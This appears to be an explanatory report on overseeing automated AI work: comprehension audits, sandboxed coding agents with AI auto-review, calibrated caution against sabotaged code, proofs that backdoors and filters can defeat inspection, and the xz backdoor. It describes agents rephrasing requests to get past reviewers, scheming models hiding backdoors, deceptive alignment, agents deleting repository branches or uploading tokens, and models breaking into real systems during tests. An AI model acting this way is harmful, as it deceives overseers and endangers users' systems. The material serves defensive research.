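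### Testing whether people still understand the code

Only someone who understands a program can write good rules for it, and AI companies may be running short of such people. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who helped search Lean's kernel for mistakes, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research and, instead of testing the code, test the staff who approved the work on their understanding of it.

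The auditors would sample "contributions", such as a finished experiment, a new data set or a change to how the company trains its models. Each contribution may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors would choose some for their importance or because of warning signs, such as a fall in review comments, and others at random. If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

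| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits are therefore enough to detect that people no longer understand a quarter of the work. If only one contribution in 1,000 were a problem, 17 audits would have less than a 2% chance of finding one.

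The audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The staff get short notice, so that they can't cram, and it lasts perhaps 90 minutes. They may use software to find and display their work, but they have to answer without help from AI. For every important question about the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process, at least one of them must show a thorough understanding. For the results, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

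Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software runs many experiments and automatically passes on the best model. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and says the software leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The software could therefore pass on a model from an unfinished run as the best, and the team fails the audit because nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened.

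In a second invented case, an engineer draws a faulty conclusion from a repeated test but can explain what happened and admits the gap when questioned. The engineer's team passes because the audit covers understanding, not research quality.

After a failure, the company would have to pause development of that contribution and the release of any system that depends on it until the team fixed the problem and showed that it understood the work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would face no penalty, and teams could appeal.

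No company has tried this yet. The evidence that it is needed comes from 2,135 public code repositories, most of them belonging to AI developers. Compared with early 2024, reviewers by June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with traceable AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, although fewer comments could also mean the code is cleaner or more repetitive.

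An audit also can't show that a program has no backdoor, since a team can understand everything its code is meant to do and still miss a hidden trigger. Audits probably help narrow oversight mainly indirectly, by giving people a reason to keep reading what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They concede that if the pilot turned up no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff were well informed or the test was too easy.

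### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

Winninger's proposed system also confines the coding model to a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of websites, though the experiment didn't test this part. OpenAI similarly confines its coding agent, Codex, to a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands on the local machine without network access. It has to ask permission for anything outside the sandbox. The machine enforces these limits whatever the model outputs, much like the run-time monitors that Schneider studied.

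People are poor at answering approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who tire of the requests and switch the sandbox off, or who approve commands they don't understand. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write.

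Auto-review uses a second AI agent whose only job is to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead. The working agent is a bad judge of this because its training rewards finishing the task, so it may treat a limit as an obstacle. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stops and asks the user after the other three. Without auto-review, the user would have been interrupted 720 times.

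The product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, explains that the reviewer sees the request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and the results of earlier commands, but not the working agent's private reasoning. After a refusal, Codex receives an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The system ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews, which limits the agent's chances to get a request accepted by rephrasing it.

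Dangerous requests are rare in real use, so Trębacz and colleagues measured recall mainly on artificial ones:

| Test | Recall | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 90.3% | Unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations |
| Prompt injection | 99.3% | Attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% | Whole sequences of actions, caught if the reviewer would refuse any one of them |

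An overeager agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

The 99.3% recall figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them lowers recall to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let these attacks through mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench score is also generous, because it counts a refusal even if it comes after the harmful step.

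Auto-review agreed with users on 99.1% of the requests they had approved themselves. If that rate holds in general, it would refuse six or seven of every 720 requests that a user would have approved, so the seven refusals in the illustration are not evidence that it stopped seven harmful actions. The illustration shows that the reviewer rarely refuses a request, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm the reviewer prevents.

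### How the reviewer compares with people

The best evidence that an AI reviewer catches dangerous commands better than a person comes from a rival product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved the agent's commands as they went. At one point the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

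The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most users. Even so, the gap is so large that replacing a tired human with an AI reviewer probably improves oversight of routine work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 19.03% when it ran with full access. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. But the result suggests that the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's own test overstated how well Auto-review would catch attacks designed by others.

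Trębacz and colleagues report that both people and AI models have misled their system's reviewer into approving commands. The developers are fixing these cases but don't expect this kind of system ever to give deterministic guarantees. They also say that it doesn't protect against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. For example, it could put a backdoor in the payroll program by editing only files that it has permission to edit.

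Confinement helps a great deal against accidents. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to Sottiaux, the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. This happened most often to people who had turned off the sandbox and Auto-review.

### Drawing the boundary

The reviewer's workload depends on what the sandbox already allows. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises widening the sandbox slightly, for instance by adding a folder or allowing one exact command, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same approach to the company's own network access, with a policy that allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

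The reviewer also needs to know what the user has authorised, which is often vague. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines this exactly for a benchmark by giving each task a set of things the agent may modify, such as particular jobs, services or branches of the code. An action is authorised if everything it explicitly targets is in that set. This gives the reviewer a specification, and a tester can count both the unauthorised actions the reviewer approves and the authorised ones it blocks. But an agent can still harm something it has permission to change.

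Some companies now sort finished code in a similar way. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes Meta's system RADAR, which accepts low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and an AI review. People review the risky ones. The guarantee depends heavily on the risk score, because no person reviews a dangerous change that gets a low score.

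### Holding harm to a chosen rate

How much harm gets through depends on more than the reviewer's recall. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that lets the overseer choose the long-run rate of harm in advance. It builds on conformal decision theory, a way of adjusting a decision rule after each mistake without assuming anything about how often risks arise.

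Suppose the payroll company lets an agent handle corrections to people's pay. For each correction the agent can pay at once or hold the payment for a clerk. Holding it is the baseline, a cautious option that must always be available. The agent gives each option a a usefulness score U. Several weaker overseers then score both options too, and the penalty Δ for paying at once is the sum of the differences between their scores for that option and for the baseline:

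Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline)|,

where a is the option and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system picks the option with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a). The number λ sets how cautious the system is, and it is the only thing the method calibrates. The overseers themselves don't get any better.

If paying at once has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 1.5, and holding the payment has a usefulness of 0.3 and no penalty, the system pays at once when λ is below 0.4 and holds the payment otherwise.

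After each decision the company finds out how much harm resulted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(harm − α),

where α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the steps. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless decisions to cancel out one harmful one, which is exactly a 5% rate.

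The guarantee is that after n decisions the average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the system choose the baseline in every situation. The starting value must be no higher than λ̄ + η. The proof is short. After n decisions with total harm H, λ has changed by η(H − αn). It can never rise above λ̄ + η, because once it reaches λ̄ the system makes only harmless choices and λ stops rising. H therefore can't exceed αn by more than (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1.

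This holds for every possible sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. But the guarantee can take many decisions to become useful. If λ̄ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term after n decisions is 11/n. With a 5% target, the limit is 16% after 100 decisions, 6% after 1,100 and 5.1% after 11,000.

### What the guarantee needs

The baseline must be harmless. Holding a payment is nearly harmless, unless the employee urgently needs the money. But for some tasks, such as responding to an attack on a computer system, doing nothing can be the worst choice.

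At least one overseer must also score every other option differently from the baseline, and the number of situations and actions must be finite. If the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, the guarantee holds only with a very large λ, which makes the system reject most useful actions too.

For backdoors, the hardest condition to meet is that the company must observe the harm after each decision. The company usually learns of a wrong payment when someone complains, and Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D decisions adds only D/n to the limit. Random errors in measuring harm also matter less over time if they average out to zero. Hidden backdoors cause errors that don't average out, because the company records zero harm whenever it misses one. If it eventually discovers a random half of the backdoors it accepts, a recorded rate of 5% means a real rate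 of about 10%.

### Results on code and in games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the experimenters secretly told it to insert a vulnerability into the most thorough solution. The least thorough solution was never sabotaged and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution, and each copy saw only the proposed change and four randomly chosen files. The experimenters knew which solutions they had sabotaged, so the system always learned the true harm.

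The last column of the table is derived from the published figures. It shows how many problems a company would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the least and the most thorough solution, with the odds set to give the same rate of vulnerable code.

| Setting | Vulnerable solutions accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
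| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its target each time, but the overseers' scores raised the share of problems solved by at most about one percentage point over random choice. With a 5% target, the company would also accept 15 vulnerable solutions to solve only seven more problems than with the safe option.

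The method's main advantage is that it adapts to how often the model sabotages its work. A company choosing at random would need to know that rate in advance to get the proportions right. In another test, the rate of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% for 100 problems. With a 5% target, the method accepted vulnerable code in 6.1% of cases during that period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote of the overseers with a threshold that also adjusted over time.

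The researchers also tried the method on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight. In a second game it lost more reward, earning 343 points at the 15% target instead of 435.

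Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. A payroll agent could make 10,000 correct payments, then empty the company's account in a single transfer, and still stay far below a 5% target.

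## Proved limits on detecting backdoors and filtering outputs

Overman and Bayati's guarantee depends on the company eventually discovering the harm it has accepted, and a well-hidden backdoor might never be found. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some AI models can contain backdoors that no reviewer with a realistic amount of computing power can find.

The proofs share the idea that two things can differ even though no efficient test can tell them apart. Suppose one machine prints a million random bits, and another stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. The second machine can print at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings, a tiny share of all million-bit strings. Someone with unlimited time could try every key to work out which machine printed a given string. But 2²⁵⁶ keys are far too many to try in practice, and a good generator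 leaves no useful shortcut.

To make this exact, let X and Y be two random sources and let D be a test that answers yes or no. The advantage of D is

|P(D(X) = yes) − P(D(Y) = yes)|.

X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c.

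Suppose that X produces clean models, Y produces backdoored ones, and D is a reviewer that answers yes when it suspects a backdoor. Its recall is P(D(Y) = yes), and its false positive rate is P(D(X) = yes). If X and Y are indistinguishable, the two rates must be almost equal. A reviewer that flags 5% of clean models also flags about 5% of backdoored ones, so passing the review is almost no evidence that a model is clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor before the review, so do about one in 1,000 of those that pass. An efficient check that never passed a backdoored model would have to reject nearly every clean one.

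### Hiding a backdoor in a trained model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors exist. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

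There are two main results, which differ in what the inspector may see:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer |
| What the inspector sees | The model's answers to any inputs the inspector chooses | The whole model, its training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse | For one kind of network, certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices) are hard; for the other, finding a faint pattern planted in random data is hard |
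| Someone who has seen triggered inputs | Still can't make new ones | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |

In the black-box case, even an inspector who could query both the original model and the backdoored one would be unable to find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures are infeasible to forge.

The white-box result is more surprising because the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Leike's example, in which a reviewer carefully reads the training code and approves it, involves this kind of attack. There is also good reason to accept the lattice assumption, since encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on it.

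Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it doesn't carry over directly to today's models because it covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Real models have many layers, and training changes them all. Kalavasis and colleagues later covered arbitrary networks, including language models, but their method needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the method also requires the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, so it doesn't compare backdoored models with normally trained ones.

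That paper presents backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power the inspector has. This is possible only if backdoored models, as a group, look almost exactly like honest ones, so honest models must nearly always have the same weakness. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to use it, and inspecting the model cannot reveal whether someone has that knowledge.

### Checking the training instead

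The bank can get around some of these limits by checking how the company made the model, because the theorem about inspecting the finished product doesn't apply to that check. In verified delegation, the company proves to the bank that it ran the agreed training procedure. The bank must also make sure the random numbers weren't rigged, for instance by supplying them itself or having several independent servers generate them together.

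Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps only if the bank knows which training procedure it wants. If the bank is paying for expertise as well as computing power, it has no agreed procedure to hold the company to.

Training the finished model further does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that behaves identically but does not change when trained further by the standard method.

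The bank can also make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. This cancels the backdoor if the attacker's alterations are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations, and too much noise makes the model useless.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without detecting them to washing hands without first checking for germs. The methods build on research from the 1980s into programs that correct their own errors.

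As a simplified example, suppose a program should multiply any number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep the last three digits, so that 123 gives 861. An attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 123. The overseer picks a random number, say 600, and asks for the answers to 723 (123 + 600) and 600 instead of asking about 123 directly. The answers are 61 and 200. Subtracting gives −139, and adding 1,000 gives 861, the correct answer for 123.

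Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a completely random number, so the attacker can't arrange for the overseer to ask about a corrupted input. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, one attempt fails at most 2% of the time. The majority answer from five attempts is wrong at most about one time in 13,000. The overseer doesn't need to know that the factor is 7, only that the correct rule is a multiplication.

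The theorems similarly require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the true answers, not the suspicious model, so the attacker can't influence them. The overseer also doesn't need to see inside the model. The cleaned answer may still be wrong, but it is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

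Goldwasser and colleagues also show that every method of this kind needs assumptions about the data, and they describe their evidence as preliminary. The methods rely on regular structure in the task, as Freivalds' test for matrix products does. Tax rules are full of thresholds and exceptions, so the payroll company probably could not use these methods for its whole program.

### A game played one input at a time

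An overseer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still notice when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game about a class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from the class.
2. Chance selects one input x\* from that distribution as the trigger.
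3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. The defender can see the whole function.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

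The defender can win this game because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ only on that input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which was which. The attacker must also choose the original function, f, before seeing the trigger. Otherwise it could start with a function that already had a backdoor at that trigger and remove it.

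When computing power is unlimited, the defender's chance of success depends on ε and on d, the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the rules "flag every payment above t", one for each amount t, have a VC dimension of 1. For any single payment, one rule flags it and another passes it, but given two payments of different amounts, no rule flags the smaller and passes the larger.

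The defender can win with confidence close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. It trains a new function on a small random sample of the suspicious function's outputs, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote of the new functions' outputs on the input it received. If the result differs from the suspicious function's output, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample is small enough to have at most a 20% chance of including an altered input, so most of the new functions resemble the original.

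The proof gives the defender a win probability of at least 1 − 15dε. With d = 10 and one altered input in a million, that is 99.985%. For neural networks, though, d is roughly the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the guarantee reaches 99% only if the attacker altered at most one input in 1.5 trillion. The defence in the proof can also take exponential time.

### Which classes an efficient defender can protect

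A defender with limited time can use the same strategy if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function.

Small decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the attacker may change the tree's output on very few inputs, the trigger will probably reach an unusually deep leaf. Few ordinary inputs go that deep, so the defender only has to count the tests. For a tree with 100 leaves and random yes-or-no inputs, rejecting any input that goes through at least 14 different tests wins at least 99% of the time,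 as long as the attacker changed the output on fewer than one input in 100 million.

| Class of functions | Efficiently defendable? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently learnable class | Yes | ε must be small enough |
| Small decision trees | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once | All inputs equally likely |
| A contrived class of random functions | Yes, although not efficiently learnable | Programs can consult a shared random function |
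| Small circuits with few layers | Unknown | |
| All circuits of reasonable size | No | One-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist |

The last row matters most, because circuits can express essentially anything that programs or neural networks can calculate. Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

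With ordinary code, the payroll company has an option that the game leaves out. It can refuse any program its reviewers can't read, just as Linux refuses programs its verifier can't analyse. That would exclude the attacker's circuit, which has to be scrambled. But the same rule would also exclude every large neural network, because reviewers can't read any of them.

### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

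Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to misbehave later. ARC's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a reliably cooperative model to the original function and a deceptive model to the backdoored function. The trigger is any input with clues that training is over.

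According to the post, the voting defence probably wouldn't transfer to a deceptive model that arose from ordinary training rather than an adversary's design. The defence works by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger, but this model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. The defence also trains new models, using a process similar to the one that made the first model deceptive.

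The researchers see more promise in defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, such as counting questions in a decision tree. Such a defence might detect the mechanism by which a model concludes that training is over. But the researchers have few examples of these defences, and Thomas Read found an obstacle. Read's formula contains a backdoor for one input, yet on random inputs every component regularly receives every combination of signals, so a defender who looked for unusual signals at single components would miss the backdoor.

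Detecting backdoors may also be easier in this case than the impossibility result implies. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily find the backdoor. An AI company can observe the whole training process, which ARC suggests might help in a similar way, though nobody has yet proved that it does.

### Filters for prompts and outputs

Many companies put a filter in front of a model to block harmful requests, and another behind it to block harmful answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on both kinds of filter.

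The theorem on prompt filters concerns a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that runs much faster than the model. The filter's developers may test it against the model beforehand, but in use it has no access to the model's weights. It must accept innocent prompts, so it can't block everything. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

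The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open, even with many computers in parallel. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. If the model and the attacker share a secret, the proof only has to assume that one-way functions exist, and the result extends to every efficient filter, including those stronger than the model.

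The theorem on outputs covers filters with more computing power than the model. For any model, there is a measure of harm and a second model, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful by that measure. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and evaluating it may take far more computation than either the model or the filter can perform.

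Ball and colleagues conclude that a company can't make an AI system safe by putting its intelligence in one component and its judgement in another. A filter much weaker than the model will miss some attacks. A filter as capable as the model could replace the model, but the company would still have to establish that the filter was safe. They make the same argument against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use an AI that pursues no goals as a guardrail for one that does.

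### Testing the conclusion

The theorems prove that some models defeat every filter of the stated kind. They don't show that any existing model does, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that an outside body's filter has to work on any model it is applied to. They add that seemingly contrived weaknesses have been exploited before, as in 2016, when thieves took more than $60 million through an Ethereum contract flaw that had seemed to be only of theoretical interest.

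That reply is reasonable for a regulator who wants a guarantee covering all models. It is weaker for a company with one model, which may be able to restrict what prompts look like or inspect how its supplier trained the model.

The theorem about outputs depends even more on its setting. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A narrow check is such a case. The payroll company's monitor, for example, only has to compare account numbers, so cryptography cannot disguise a payment to the wrong account as a payment to the right one.

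The theorem does rule out assuming that a payment is harmless because it goes to the right account, since the payment can still be part of a fraud. In an example from Ball and colleagues, a business plan can satisfy every listed rule while quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

The theorems show that certain outside filters fail, but this is no evidence that judgement inside the model would work, or that anyone can build good judgement into a model or verify that it is there. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, has a more modest title and says that no external mechanism will work "in the worst case". It recommends giving government auditors access to models' weights. This would remove one of the filter's disadvantages, but the 2022 white-box result shows that even full access isn't always enough.

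### Reading a backdoor from a page of weights

In November 2026, Fatih Bulut published an experiment with a much more encouraging result. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* considers a team that trusts a small code-writing model and receives an update to it from a supplier. The team has a brief describing what the update should change. A script compares the old and new weights and prints one page listing the words and symbols that the update affects most. GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, the brief and six example tasks, and decides whether the update does anything relevant to security that isn't in the brief.

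Whenever a secret phrase appeared in the request, the main backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong web address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 plain clean updates, or 2.2%.

Two controls suggest that the reviewer was responding to real evidence. When Bulut removed the lines of the page that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other lines. When the brief, which acts as the specification here, permitted the change of address, the reviewer flagged only one.

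The language model may have added little. On the same pages, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% and a short script that looked for new words in web addresses scored 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score is the average of two rates: the share of correct verdicts on cases that should be flagged and the share on cases that shouldn't. With the threshold Bulut had set in advance, the script also caught 40 of the 47, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean updates.

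The method did much worse on backdoors it wasn't designed for. The reviewer flagged 6 of 15 updates that added an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another AI model proposed two further kinds of harmful change, and the reviewer caught 2 of 16 such changes. It caught 15 of 16 of the main backdoors when the supplier had used the highest rate of poisoned training examples, and 11 of 16 at the lowest rate.

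Bulut also describes separate audits of larger models in which someone had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could run the models as well as inspect them, flagged 73% and 56% of 114 such models, respectively. Of 103 unedited models, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. GPT-6 Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never judged an unedited model to be clean.

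### Why a good average does not contradict the theorems

Bulut's inspector catching 40 of 47 backdoors is compatible with the proof that backdoors can be undetectable, because the two results concern different attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that there is a way of planting backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect. Bulut measured how one inspector performed against one ordinary way of planting them. Rice's theorem is likewise compatible with many programs being easy to judge.

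"Worst case" here refers to the choice of attacker. An attacker who uses the undetectable method doesn't need luck, because almost every model they produce is hard to tell from a clean one.

A few such attackers would barely affect a measured average. Suppose 1,000 updates contain backdoors, 990 planted by ordinary methods and 10 by an undetectable one. A reviewer with Bulut's rates would catch about 843 of the 990 and probably none of the 10. Its overall recall would be 84.3% instead of 85.1%, a difference few experiments could detect.

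How much a clean verdict reduces the risk depends on the kind of attacker. If one update in 100 contains an ordinary backdoor, a clean verdict at Bulut's rates reduces the risk to about one in 650. If the backdoors are undetectable, the risk stays at one in 100. A company that relies on the one-in-650 figure assumes that its supplier is no more sophisticated than the attacker in the experiment, and Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

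Attackers who can only influence the labels on a model's training examples can't reach the worst case (Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model won't learn the backdoor either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

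This result mainly helps a defender who has already caught the attacker using the backdoor, because it requires examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. It concerns working out the rule and doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover a supplier who controls the weights or the random numbers, as the malicious company in the bank example does.

An ordinary attacker may still escape a check that relies on the wrong evidence. Bulut planted the same web-address backdoor in 48 updates that used LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The reviewer flagged none of them when it read the page of weights, but it flagged 41 when it instead read a comparison of how the old and new models responded to the six example tasks.

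## Harm that passes through the unchecked parts

Bulut's reviewer missed every LoRA backdoor when it read the page of weights, because the evidence was somewhere else. Harm can get past even a flawless check in this way. A narrow guarantee promises that a property holds for a certain scope, provided that the trusted base works, and that leaves four places where things can go wrong:

| Where the harm lies | What it could look like at the payroll company |
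|---|---|
| Outside the scope | The source code is clean, but the installer that staff download contains something extra |
| Between separately checked pieces | One change writes bank details to a log, and another sends the logs to a supplier |
| In the trusted base | The compiler adds a backdoor while translating clean code |
| In the people and procedures around the check | The reviewer flags a change, and a busy manager approves it anyway |

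### Outside the scope: the xz compromise

Most Linux systems include xz, a set of free compression tools. In early 2024 someone used it to plant a backdoor in SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote server.

Anyone could read the source code of xz in its public repository, but Linux distributions often build their packages from release archives, bundles of files that maintainers publish with each version. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the part of the backdoor that activated the rest was only in the archives. The bulk of the backdoor was also in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that someone looking at the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

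People who reviewed the login program would also have missed the backdoor. The program doesn't use xz directly, but several distributions modify it to work with another component that depends on the xz library. A reviewer could have read every line of the original login program and correctly found no backdoor.

Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, found the xz backdoor by accident. He noticed logins on his test systems using a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and at first assumed that only one distribution's copy was affected. By then the first backdoored version had been out for about a month, but few distributions had adopted it outside their pre-release versions.

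A narrow check could have covered part of this gap. Comparing each archive with the repository would have revealed the code that activated the backdoor. Maintainers often legitimately add automatically generated files to archives, so somebody would still have had to read the differences, but that is much less work than reading the whole program.

Monitoring can have the same kind of gap. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but the partner's system had left it open by mistake. Anthropic had spent months improving its monitoring of AI agents inside the company, but according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

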